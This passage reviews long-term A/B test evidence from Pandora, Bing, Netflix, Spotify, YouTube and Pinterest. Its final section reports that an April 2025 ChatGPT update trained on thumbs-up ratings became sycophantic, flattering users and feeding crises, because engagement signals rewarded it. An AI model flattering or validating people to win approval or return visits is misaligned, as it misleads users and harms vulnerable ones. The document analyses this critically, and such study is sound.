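Other effects can build up slowly too. Sigerson and colleagues report that participants in a workshop said ranking changes on social media can take about a month to reach half of their long-run effect on daily users. If that effect also follows an exponential curve, it reaches 28% of its long-run size by the end of a 14-day test and 77% by the end of a 63-day test.

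Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) found that people learned to click advertisements more or less often depending on the quality of the ones they had already seen or clicked. Google used this finding to predict long-term effects from early measurements, and it cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. They report that this was good for both users and the business. However, each study took about three months, so they had very few data points for their predictions, and they found the effects of changes to page design much harder to predict.

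Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) describe a similar experiment at LinkedIn in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) points out that these designs can still mislead if the analyst looks only at people who remain active. If heavier advertising drives away 100 of 1,000 users and the other 900 click 5% more, clicks per active user rise but total clicks fall by 5.5%.

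### Twenty-one months on Pandora

The radio service Pandora ran a much longer test. From June 2014 to April 2016, it gave nine groups of listeners different amounts of advertising, from three breaks an hour with one advertisement each to six breaks with two. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the results for almost 35 million people, including a control group of 18 million. The heaviest schedule had four times as many advertising slots per hour as the lightest, but listeners assigned to it heard only 84% more advertisements per hour, because some slots went unsold and the test covered just the mobile app.

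By the final month, the group that heard the most advertisements listened for 2.9% fewer hours than the control group, and the group that heard the fewest listened for 1.8% more. Each extra advertisement per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. Most of the loss came from people who listened on fewer days or stopped, and only 18% came from people listening less on the days they listened. The gaps between the groups kept growing for 12 to 15 months, and Goli and colleagues estimate that a test of a month or two could have understated the eventual effect by a factor of three.

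An early test would have got the direction right, but an error of this size can still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a change adds 1% to revenue per hour of listening and reduces listening by 0.5% in the first month. It looks profitable, but if the reduction later grows to 1.5%, the change loses money.

*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment that covered more than seven million users for 18 months. The effect on listening again took more than a year to settle, but the effect on subscriptions took less than six months, so how long a test needs to run depends on the outcome being measured.

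Goli and colleagues also tried to estimate the effect without the experiment, using only the control group's records.

| Estimated effect of one more advertisement per hour | Hours listened | Days listened |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Comparing listeners who heard more and fewer advertisements | −3.5% | −1.1% |
| The same, adjusted for age, zip code and earlier listening | −6.3% | −4.2% |
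| Using differences in advertisers' demand across regions and age groups | −11.5% | −8.9% |
| Following the same listeners over 20 months | −6.6% | −2.4% |

Adjusting for differences between listeners, which is meant to reduce bias, made the estimate for hours worse. One likely reason for the bias is that advertisers limit how often a person hears the same advertisement. Someone who listens all day uses up the available advertisements and then hears fewer per hour, so in the records it looks as if fewer advertisements make people listen longer. For paid subscriptions, the estimate from the records had the wrong sign. It implied that more advertising puts people off subscribing, but in the experiment each extra advertisement per hour raised the share of subscribers by 0.14 percentage points.

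### Effects that changed direction or faded

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments, one at Facebook and one at YouTube, in which the early effect was in the opposite direction from the later one. Sigerson and colleagues add Facebook's test of notifications and Pinterest's test of badges, the small markers on an app's icon that show something is waiting.

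| Change | Early effect | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some content-quality rules from its ranking | About 0.4% more posts seen after 1 month | Less activity after 2 years |
| YouTube ranks tabloid-style videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after 3 weeks | More watch time than the holdout after 3 months |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
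| Bing shows worse search results | More visits per user for 3 days | Fewer visits after about 2 weeks |
| Pinterest adds badges | 7% more daily users | 2.5% more daily users |

In Facebook's ranking test, the rules against clickbait and against pages that exist mainly to show advertisements mattered most. A plausible explanation is that such content gets clicks immediately but gradually lowers people's opinion of the service. But the public evidence is thin. The Facebook results come from leaked documents and a journalist's book, and the YouTube results come from an executive quoted in a book on management. Cunningham and colleagues don't report the size of either late effect.

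The Bing experiment is much better documented. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, divided 2.2 million users into two groups and gave one group an older, worse ranking algorithm for 47 days. On the first day, those users made over 2% more searches per visit because they had to rephrase their queries. They also visited slightly more often for three days. Their visits then declined, and the difference from the control group first became statistically significant after almost two weeks, when they were visiting less often. Over the whole test, they were active on 0.3% fewer days than the control group, but they were no quicker to abandon Bing completely.

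The average effect is small partly because most people's top results hardly changed. Song and colleagues looked separately at about 5,000 users who first met a clearly worse result after the third week. Compared with similar people in the control group, their visits fell by about 5% within days and by as much as 20% later. They also lost trust in Bing and started using it for easier tasks, which a count of visits alone would have missed. The share of their searches meant only to find a particular website, such as Facebook, rose from about 40% to as much as 64%.

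Bing had a similar experience by accident. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe a bug that gave users in one test very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and the advertisements looked better by comparison. To explain why more queries can be a bad sign, the researchers split the monthly total into three parts:

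queries = users × visits per user × queries per visit.

Bad search results immediately raise the number of queries per visit, and can later lower both the number of users and the number of visits per user. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend judging changes mainly by visits per user. Song and colleagues' experiment shows that even this measure can move in the wrong direction for a few days.

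Pinterest's badges seem to have had a *novelty effect*, in which people react to something because it is new and then lose interest. The opposite is a *primacy effect*, in which people used to the old version need time to adapt, so the benefit of the new one grows. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes how Microsoft has detected both by comparing the gap between two groups early in a test with the gap later on. This method requires no extra group of users, but a seasonal change can look like either effect. If the gap is changing, the researchers usually recommend running the test longer.

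A measured effect can seem to grow over time even if nobody's behavior changes, because a running average that begins with an unlucky day will drift back up toward the true value. In one test that Kohavi and colleagues describe, the cumulative effect started well below zero and climbed steadily for four days, which could be mistaken for users coming to like the change.

### Two hundred tests at Netflix

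These experiments are individual cases, and people may have reported them because they were surprising. The Netflix study by Zhang and colleagues is more systematic, covering 1,098 new versions of personalization algorithms. A version passed if it beat the control by a statistically significant amount. Decisions based on 14 and 63 days of data agreed about 95% of the time, but only 79% of the versions that passed at 14 days also passed at 63 days (the *precision*), and only 65% of those that passed at 63 days had passed at 14 days (the *recall*).

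The following counts, for 1,000 versions, are a reconstruction that fits all three percentages.

| | Passes after 63 days | Does not pass after 63 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on 14-day data | 62 | 16 | 78 |
| Does not pass on 14-day data | 33 | 889 | 922 |
| Total | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |

The early and 63-day decisions agree for 951 of the 1,000 versions, or 95%, with 62 launched and 889 rejected under both. Precision is 79%, because 62 of the 78 versions launched under the early decisions are also launched under the 63-day decisions. Recall is 65%, because the 63-day decisions launch 95 versions and the early decisions include only 62 of them. Agreement is high because most new versions fail on both measures. Launching nothing would match the 63-day decisions 90.5% of the time.

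None of the versions that passed on the early data, including the 16 mistaken launches, was significantly worse than the control after 63 days. By this reconstruction, about 86 of Netflix's 1,098 versions passed early. If they were independent, finding no harmful ones would still be consistent with a true rate of harmful versions of up to about 3.4%.

The early data were worse at detecting harm. Zhang and colleagues report that 21% of the 63-day results were significant in either direction, compared with 13.5% of the early ones. Subtracting the versions that passed leaves about 11.5% that were significantly worse after 63 days and 5.7% that looked significantly worse in the early data. The early data therefore missed at least half of the clearly harmful versions. This matters if the company launches changes that look neutral, for example to save money, rather than only clear improvements.

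Zhang and colleagues argue that the benefits of shorter tests probably outweigh their errors. With 65% recall, Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to find the same gains, and shorter tests could make room for up to 300% more. This assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the existing ones.

The two measures can agree more easily than it may appear, because the 63-day result averages all 63 days, including the first 14. Suppose a version's effect on daily viewing is +1 minute for the first two weeks and −0.2 minutes for the next seven. The average is (14 × 1 − 49 × 0.2)/63, or about +0.07 minutes a day, so the two measures agree on the sign even though the effect has been negative since day 15. Sixty-three days is also short compared with the year or more that Pandora's listeners took to adjust.

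### Testing the experts' conclusion

Participants in the workshop largely agreed that effects seldom change sign between the short and the long run. The three exceptions they named were changes to content quality or relevance, games that push players hard to spend money, and some pricing tests, such as those for stays that people book in advance. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest proxy, the early value of the outcome the company cares about. Netflix's early predictions used only this kind of data. Sigerson and colleagues also cite Microsoft researchers who could not find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

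Microsoft counts a reversal only if the early effect was significant. Bing's experiment with deliberately worse search results would not count, because the early rise in visits was not significant, although a team that looked only at the first three days might have drawn the wrong conclusion. Running a test longer also does not always make late results more certain. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key measures, the margin of error in the percentage effect did not shrink over time.

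The early value of an outcome is a weaker proxy in some settings. The workshop participants mention new products, rare purchases such as travel bookings, and services where raising short-term revenue reduces use. Song and colleagues tried to predict whether individual Bing users would visit more or less often in the following week. Predictions based only on past visits were little better than chance, while a model that also used clicks and other behavior was right 72% of the time. Predicting one person's behavior is a different problem from predicting the average effect of a change, but the result suggests that other signals can add information. The workshop also judged proxies mainly by whether they led to the same decision, which is a lower standard than estimating the size of an effect. A one-month test at Pandora would have done well by that standard.

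The workshop's authors include people from Netflix, Meta, Google, Pinterest, Airbnb, Uber, Booking.com and Roblox. People at such companies see far more experiments than the companies publish, so their judgment deserves considerable weight. But none of the authors' listed organizations is mainly a chatbot company, and Sigerson and colleagues say only that a similar problem "may exist" for chatbots.

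The participants think the public literature exaggerates reversals because they make better stories. This is probably true, but other kinds of selection work in the opposite direction. Companies that stop tests with bad early results never find out whether those results would have improved. YouTube would not have learned that watch time recovered if it had stopped after the loss. Companies also influence what outsiders learn. Pandora let Goli and colleagues publish on the understanding that they would not discuss what the results meant for its policies. The trial's public registration, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Advertising* (Reiley, 2018), dates from two years after the experiment ended, so it could not commit anyone to reporting the outcome.

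There are also too few long experiments to measure how rare reversals are. Sigerson and colleagues could name only seven platforms that run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. If 1% of all changes eventually reverse, a company that tests 10,000 changes a year will have about 100 reversals, but if it follows only ten of those changes for a year, it has about a 90% chance of seeing none. The participants acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

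For a system that learns from fast signals, which kinds of changes reverse matters more than how often reversals occur overall. Most changes that engineers propose don't affect the quality of content. But a recommender trained on clicks can raise its reward by showing more clickbait, so its changes are more likely to reverse than those in an average experiment. It also uses clicks to predict later visits, which is harder than predicting later visits from early ones, and most of the reassuring evidence compares early and late values of the same outcome.

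Nearly all of these experiments measure use or revenue. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being or political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. By the sample-size formula used for A/B tests, detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations requires about 6,400 survey respondents per group, and detecting 0.01 requires 160,000. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis uses a nine-year Facebook holdout to study how ads affect consumers' welfare.

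In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users of a new ranking method and a group that had stayed on the old one for six months. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey could reliably detect an average effect as small as about 0.018 standard deviations. This is good evidence against a large average effect, but weak evidence about effects on vulnerable minorities. If the new ranking had lowered well-being by 0.1 standard deviations for one user in ten and not changed it for the rest, the average drop would have been 0.01 standard deviations, which the survey would probably have missed.

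## Live tests of recommenders trained on slow outcomes

Several companies have trained their recommenders on slow outcomes as well as measuring them. Some of these systems learn the long-run value of each recommendation directly. Others break that value into simpler predictions, or reward early behavior that tends to precede a return visit.

### Learning long-run value directly

Reinforcement learning suits the problem in principle, because its value functions already count later rewards. One difficulty is that most recommenders show lists. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 videos from 1,000, so a system can't learn a separate value for every list. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), an early project with live tests on YouTube, assumes that later rewards depend only on which video the user clicks. The value of a list is then

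sum over its videos of P(user clicks the video) × long-run value of that click,

and the system only has to learn the value of each click.

In practice, recommenders trained for long-term outcomes had short horizons. According to *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, the YouTube system maximized engagement time within a single viewing session. Zou and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 with one recommendation per step, which gives an effective horizon of ten recommendations.

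Their system, FeedRec, included return visits in its reward, but they tested it only on stored data. They trained it on 15 days of logs from the online retailer JD.com and scored it on the next two days, giving more weight to logged sessions that the new policy would have been likely to produce. By this estimate, a version rewarded only for quick returns got 3.7 clicks per visit, compared with 2.6 for a version rewarded only for clicks. This suggests that aiming for return visits need not reduce clicks. However, the estimates are hard to take literally, because one rival method had an estimated average gap between visits of 18.3 days, although the longest gap in the logs was 17.

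In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to optimize retention directly at Kuaishou, the company behind Kwai. They argue that a return visit results from many interactions, so it is hard to assign credit for it to single videos or lists, as ordinary ranking models require. They report that their system raised retention and daily users in live experiments, and that Kuaishou has long used it across the whole app.

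A later test at Kuaishou shows how small retention effects can be. *SWIM* (2026) describes a model that picks the best of about 70 candidate lists. The test ran for seven days on 5% of the traffic of a feed with over 400 million daily users. The new model raised time spent in the app by 0.351%, but a seven-day measure of retention by only 0.048% (95% confidence interval 0.01% to 0.09%). Few services have enough users to detect an effect that small.

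### Allowing for what users would do otherwise

Earlier systems for ranking lists typically assumed that a user who leaves a list without clicking produces no later reward. But someone who ignores the suggestions next to a YouTube video may go to the home page and find something better. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, predict three things for each video: the chance that the user clicks it on reaching it in the list, the chance that the user abandons the list there, and the *lift*. The lift is the user's expected later satisfaction after clicking minus the expected later satisfaction after abandoning the list. Under their model of how people read a list, the best order ranks videos by

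P(click) / [P(click) + P(abandon)] × lift.

In an invented example, video A has a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance of driving the user away and a lift of 4. Video B has an 8% chance of a click, a 2% chance of driving the user away and a lift of 3. Multiplying click chance by lift ranks A first, with 0.40 against 0.24. The full formula ranks B first, with 2.4 against 2.0, because A drives away too many people before they reach the next video. Showing B first gives an expected lift of 0.24 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.600, compared with 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.24 = 0.592 for showing A first.

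YouTube first launched a version that multiplied clicks by lift. It beat the previous hand-designed formula by 0.21% on the company's main measure of long-term satisfaction. Adding the chance of abandonment gained another 0.66%. These tests lasted on the order of weeks, and the system learns from the past few days of behavior, so "long-term" here is much shorter than Spotify's 60 days.

In the most informative experiment, Wu and colleagues set the value of abandoning a list to zero. Satisfaction from suggestions on the video page rose by 0.2%, but the measure for the whole of YouTube fell by 0.46%. A team that measured only the video page would therefore have launched a change that made the service worse overall.

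The main measure is based on satisfaction with the videos people watch. This is closer to users' benefit than a count of visits if the scores match what people would say about their own viewing, which the experiments don't test.

### Discoveries and habits at Spotify

Spotify's researchers wanted to optimize listening over months, which makes the noise in people's behavior a much bigger problem. They compare it to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects someone's lifelong health. Their solution in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* was to ignore most of what a listener does and predict only the listener's relationship with the recommended show. The value of a recommendation is

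[P(listens today if recommended) − P(listens today anyway)] × [expected listening days if the user listens today − expected listening days if not].

The second bracket counts only days with that show, including today. A show that someone already plays every morning therefore gets little credit, because they would probably have played it without the recommendation.

The formula depends on two main assumptions. The first is that recommending one show doesn't change how much people listen to other shows. The researchers acknowledge that this is a simplification, since a new show can displace an old one and a bad recommendation can make someone close the app. The second, a form of surrogacy, is that a recommendation affects later listening to the show only through whether the user listens now. Someone who finds a show through a recommendation should then be as likely to keep listening as a similar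 person who searched for it.

The formula becomes simpler for shows the user has never played. Spotify chose shows for a holdout group but didn't display the suggestions, and these users were roughly a tenth as likely to discover the chosen show as users who saw them. Almost all the credit for a discovery can therefore go to the recommendation, and the score is approximately

P(discovery | impression) × expected active days over 60 days after discovery.

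Suppose that 10% of the people who see show A try it and then listen on an average of three days, while 6% of those who see show B try it and listen on an average of eight days. Their scores are 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 and 0.06 × 8 = 0.48. A system trained on discoveries recommends A, while Spotify's system recommends B. For every 1,000 impressions, B brings 40 fewer discoveries but 180 more listening days.

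Splitting the score lets the company use different data for each part. The chance of discovery comes from an existing model of immediate reactions. The expected number of active days is estimated from data on everyone who discovered the show, anywhere in the app, at least 60 days earlier. When the researchers instead estimated the value of a recommendation from people's total podcast listening over 60 days, the standard error was over 350 times as large as with the split score. The data needed grow with the square of the standard error, so estimating from total listening would need more than 120,000 times as much data. That figure relies on the method's assumptions being true and comes from comparing just two policies.

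The first live test recommended one show to each user in a banner on the home screen. Editors in each of 12 markets had picked between 3 and 74 shows, and the researchers followed listeners for 60 days. For 63% of users, the versions of the recommender didn't all choose the same show. Among these users, the long-term policy raised listening time with the recommended show by 81% and active days by 32%, compared with a policy that maximized immediate listening. Fewer people tried the recommended show under the long-term policy. The median listening time also rose by more than 80%, so a few devoted fans don't explain the result. Predictions based on discoveries all over the app closely matched what banner listeners did, which supports the surrogacy assumption.

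But an 81% increase in time with one show is small relative to someone's total listening. Even with 2.56 million recommendations from the same test, the researchers couldn't detect a difference in total podcast listening between the two policies.

A second test ran for nine weeks and changed a whole shelf of suggestions, drawn from tens of thousands of eligible shows. By the eighth week, total podcast listening was 1.7% higher than under the policy that ranked shows by immediate listening. Over the first six weeks, 5.4% more users made a "lasting" discovery, meaning a new show they played on at least three days and for at least two hours in total. The gain took many weeks to build, so an early reading would have understated it. This test is much better evidence that listening to new shows didn't merely replace listening to old ones, although it may have replaced music or time away from the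 app.

### Updating on unfinished listening

Zhang and colleagues used a *Bayesian filter* to avoid the 60-day wait that left new shows with a default estimate. The filter starts with a belief about each show and revises it as listening data arrive. The belief covers the unknown share of discoverers who listen on each of the 60 days after discovery. Records of past shows supply the starting averages and the correlations between days, such as how well listening on day 2 predicts listening on day 40.

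A simplified example with invented numbers uses only day-2 returns. Across past shows, an average of 20% of discoverers returned on day 2, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Active days over the full period averaged 5, with a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation with the day-2 return rate was 0.8. For a new show, 30% of discoverers return on day 2.

If the 30% were exact, the filter would raise its forecast by 0.8 × 2 × (10/5) = 3.2 days, to 8.2. But if only 100 people have discovered the show, that share has a standard error of about 4 percentage points due to chance. The filter therefore makes only 25/(25 + 16), or 61%, of that increase and forecasts about 7.0 days. The standard deviation of the forecast falls from 2 days to about 1.6. On day 3 the filter updates again, counting only what day 2 hadn't already predicted, because one person's listening on different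 days isn't independent evidence.

The algorithm chooses a show by *Thompson sampling*. For each show, it draws one plausible set of daily shares from its current probability distribution, then recommends the show with the highest total. A show whose daily shares are uncertain will sometimes get a high total, so the algorithm occasionally recommends it and collects more data on it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the average regret per recommendation on a given day is at most

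e^(−I) × σ × √[2K ln K / (σ²/s² + N)],

plus a small rounding term. Here K is the number of shows, σ is the standard deviation of active days among listeners to the same show, and s is the standard deviation between shows' true averages. N is the number of people whose 60-day records are complete. I is the *value of progressive feedback*, which measures how much information the unfinished records add about a show's true average. The researchers calculate it as if every earlier user had tried the show, and the K in the formula accounts for the fact that each user tries only one.

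The factor e^(−I) is the uncertainty left after using the unfinished records, divided by the uncertainty without them. In the example it is about 1.6/2, so the early data lower the bound by roughly 22%. Without useful early data, I is zero, and N is also zero for the first 60 days. During that time the bound stays at s√(2K ln K), however many people use the service.

The formula is better at showing how much early data help than at predicting the actual loss. With 200 shows and the example's s of 2 days, the bound before any record is complete is 92 listening days, but a recommendation can lose at most 59.

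The filter algorithm's performance is clearer in simulations with real listening records from 200 shows, where it did only slightly worse than an impossible version that saw all 60 days immediately. An algorithm that learned only from day-2 returns kept adding regret, the reward lost by not making the best recommendations, at a steady rate. In a catalogue of 60 shows, with one replaced every day, the filter had less than half the regret of either the day-2 algorithm or one that waited for complete records. But when the researchers replaced the beliefs learned from past shows with uninformative ones, the filter did about as badly as waiting.

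The live test covered hundreds of millions of users over two months. Both groups' recommenders used the same two-part score, but the control group's learned only from complete records, while the treatment group's used the filter.

| Change per impression, compared with control | New shows | Whole shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | Nearly +30% | Slightly lower |
| Active days over 60 days | Over +50% | +7% |
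| Minutes over 60 days | Over +50% | Over +10% |

For new shows, the two figures together imply that each discovery led to roughly 15% more active days, and that the rest of the gain came from more people trying the shows. It's unclear why more people tried them, since both versions used the same model of immediate reactions, but shows that keep their listeners may also be more attractive to begin with. The filter moved impressions toward new shows that later proved good at keeping listeners, while the total number of impressions for new shows hardly changed.

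The control version already aimed at 60-day listening, so the test measures the benefit of learning about that goal faster. The evidence for choosing that goal comes from the earlier banner and shelf tests. The live version ranked shows by its average forecast instead of using Thompson sampling, so it did no deliberate exploration and the regret bound doesn't apply to it. It could still learn about a new show from people who found it by searching or elsewhere in the app, but a good show that nobody found could have stayed hidden.

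These figures count only listening that began on the shelf, so they can't show whether total listening rose. Like the earlier Spotify tests, this one measured continued use but not whether listeners valued the time.

### Rewarding behavior that predicts return

Pinterest is an app for finding and saving images, called Pins. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) wanted rewards that arrive within a session but predict whether people come back. Developers can add these rewards to an ordinary ranking model as extra things to predict, so the approach doesn't require a reinforcement learning system.

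The researchers screened about 1,000 candidate signals. They recorded what people did on a chosen day if those people had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. The target was activity on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, which about 4% reached. A model trained on the signals ranked a random person who reached the target above a random person who didn't about 65% to 70% of the time. That is a fairly weak prediction for any one person, but enough to compare signals.

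Several signals switched from positive to negative predictors of return once the researchers adjusted for how much people had seen. Suppose someone usually sees 50 Pins and clicks five, but on a free afternoon sees 100 and clicks eight. Their click rate falls from 10% to 8% even though they click more. If people with free afternoons are also more likely to return, both more clicks and a lower click rate will predict return. Pin clicks showed this pattern, as did light browsing across many categories. Saves, exploration from one Pin to related ones, and deeper engagement in several categories predicted return with or without the adjustment.

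The change of sign doesn't prove that clicks put people off, because in the example free time explains both results and clicks have no effect. Wang and colleagues also found that people returned about two hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. They describe this evidence as observational, and free time could explain it too. The case for the rewards therefore depends on the live tests, which ran for about a month on 1.5% of traffic.

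| Reward | What it counts | "Successful" sessions | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | Later saves, downloads and screenshots, with less weight for more distant ones | +0.36% for downloads and screenshots, +0.16% for saves | Weekly users +0.1% |
| Penalty for quick exits | Pins that users enlarge and leave almost at once, with no useful action afterward | +0.16% | Time in the app +0.35%, fewer Pins hidden or reported |
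| New interests | Engagement with Pins unlike the user's known interests | +0.10% | Time in the app +0.15% |

The penalty for quick exits was chosen for its link to retention, but its first version reduced retention for some users. That version counted any view shorter than one second, and overall results on the home feed improved. Longer measurement showed that less regular users were engaging less and returning less, which the average had hidden. The change had also taken activity from other parts of Pinterest, much as YouTube's video page had gained at the expense of the whole service. The researchers lowered the threshold to half a second for less regular users, and in the next month-long test the trends in daily and weekly use were positive for both regular and less regular users.

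A session counts as "successful" if the user does at least one of several things, such as searching or enlarging a Pin. That is a low standard for task success, because a session still counts if someone searches for a kitchen design and finds nothing useful. The fall in hidden and reported Pins is somewhat better evidence that people liked what they saw.

*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) tested a reward that may be closer to usefulness. The reward counts a user's return visits to Pins they saved earlier, for example to cook a saved recipe. In a two-month test with about 12 million users per group, clicks on revisited Pins rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. The gain was larger over seven days than on the same day.

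### Narrow outcomes, broad outcomes and satisfaction

The size of a gain depends heavily on how much of a person's behavior the outcome covers.

| Outcome | Gain |
|---|---|
| Time with the one recommended show, Spotify banner | 81% |
| Active days from a whole shelf, Spotify's filter | 7% |
| All podcast listening in week 8, Spotify's shelf | 1.7% |
| YouTube's main satisfaction measure, after adding abandonment | 0.66% |
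| Weekly users of Pinterest, deeper-session reward | 0.1% |
| Seven-day retention at Kuaishou, *SWIM* | 0.048% |

The methods can't be ranked by these figures, because the tests also differ in control group and length. Training on a narrow outcome makes learning possible by removing most of the noise, but it can hide losses elsewhere. The nine-week Spotify test is the most convincing of these results because the system trained on a narrow outcome and the researchers then checked a broader one.

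A satisfaction score may measure only how much people use an app. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) defines satisfaction with a short video as a weighted sum of viewing time, completion, likes, shares and comments. The weights are based on how these behaviors relate to the time people later spend in the app. A video that makes someone stay up late watching more could score well on this measure even if they regret it the next morning. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) instead uses people's answers to questionnaires.

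*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a four-week experiment on the job-matching platform Wantedly Visit, which compared a policy designed to retain users with one designed to maximize matches. The main outcome counted previously active users as lost if they never came back during the test, even if they had stopped visiting because they found a job. The researchers also checked that companies weren't leaving the platform.

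## Chatbots and coding tools trained on user reactions

Training on user reactions can change almost anything about a chatbot's replies, including their tone, accuracy and how often they end with a question, because the chatbot writes each reply instead of choosing among items that other people made, as a recommender does. Most public evidence about such training comes from company blog posts, newspaper reports and a few papers by the companies' researchers.

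These accounts are case reports, which can establish that something happened, such as a faulty update passing its tests. A company's admission of failure is usually more credible than its announcement of a success. But case reports are much weaker evidence about causes and the size of effects. Companies choose which cases to describe and often leave out how long a test ran or how many people took part, and reporters often rely on anonymous employees.

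### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In spring 2025, OpenAI combined several changes to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The changes were meant to make better use of feedback, improve the chatbot's memory and give it more recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, or excessive flattery and agreement.

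Changes to a reward can be harmless separately but harmful together. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply has the higher total as long as ratings get less than a third of the weight. One change that shifts a fifth of the total weight to ratings would keep the honest reply ahead, but a second change of the same size would bring ratings to two fifths and give the flattering reply the higher total.

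The new model did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests, and the few users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe how the company decided whether to release it, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The version that did best in the A/B test was known inside the company as HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried it and said it felt off because it was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its pre-release checks, so it had to weigh the model's good results against the team's impressions, and it went with the results.

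OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them absurdly. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, and the process took about a day.

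OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In its longer account of May 2, OpenAI blamed the combination of changes and called this an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. These explanations are compatible, but none comes from an experiment. To test them, OpenAI would have to train the same model again without the ratings reward and compare the two, and none of the accounts mentions such a comparison.

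### Return visits favored the same version

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back to HH daily. If so, short-term feedback doesn't fully explain the problem. Daily returns are a slower signal than ratings, but a team that judged the versions only by daily returns would still have wrongly chosen HH. The finding is plausible, since Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that people in experiments who talked to a sycophantic AI were more likely to say they would use it again.

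The rise in visits may have been temporary, like the one at Bing when its search results got worse, and a longer test of HH might have shown visits falling. But many people might have kept enjoying the flattery for months. In that case, the mistake was treating return visits as a sign of benefit, and a longer test would have made HH look even better. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so the public record doesn't show which would have happened. The backlash doesn't show it either, since the people who complained online may have been quite different from the average user in the test.

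Returning to the earlier version did not solve the whole problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, and these included the March version that the company had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can't account for problems that continued through the spring and summer. Without a comparison group, these cases also can't show how many of the people would have had a crisis anyway. But a person in a crisis who talks to a chatbot for hours every day still raises its retention figures.

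### OpenAI's targets since the update

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collects and uses feedback, and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests looked good. In August 2025, it said it wanted users to complete their tasks and return. It also said it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, which it did not describe. It also began reminding users to take breaks during long sessions.

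Press reports describe internal goals at OpenAI that are closer to ordinary growth targets. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees in October that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

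*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Altman declared a "code red" in December over competition from Google and asked employees to make "better use of user signals". These signals, which include one-click feedback, had significantly raised the number of daily users, and Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on them. According to further passages of the article quoted in a blog post by ziyunli, GPT-4o had learned from comparisons, shown in ChatGPT millions of times a day, in which users chose between two replies. Early versions trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, and some employees had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe.

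A target for daily users is consistent with OpenAI's public aims, because a more useful product should also attract more people. However, if the reports about HH are right, flattery can also raise the number of daily users, and that number alone can't be used to distinguish flattery from usefulness. The commercial pressure has continued. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that cancelled subscriptions remained a challenge.

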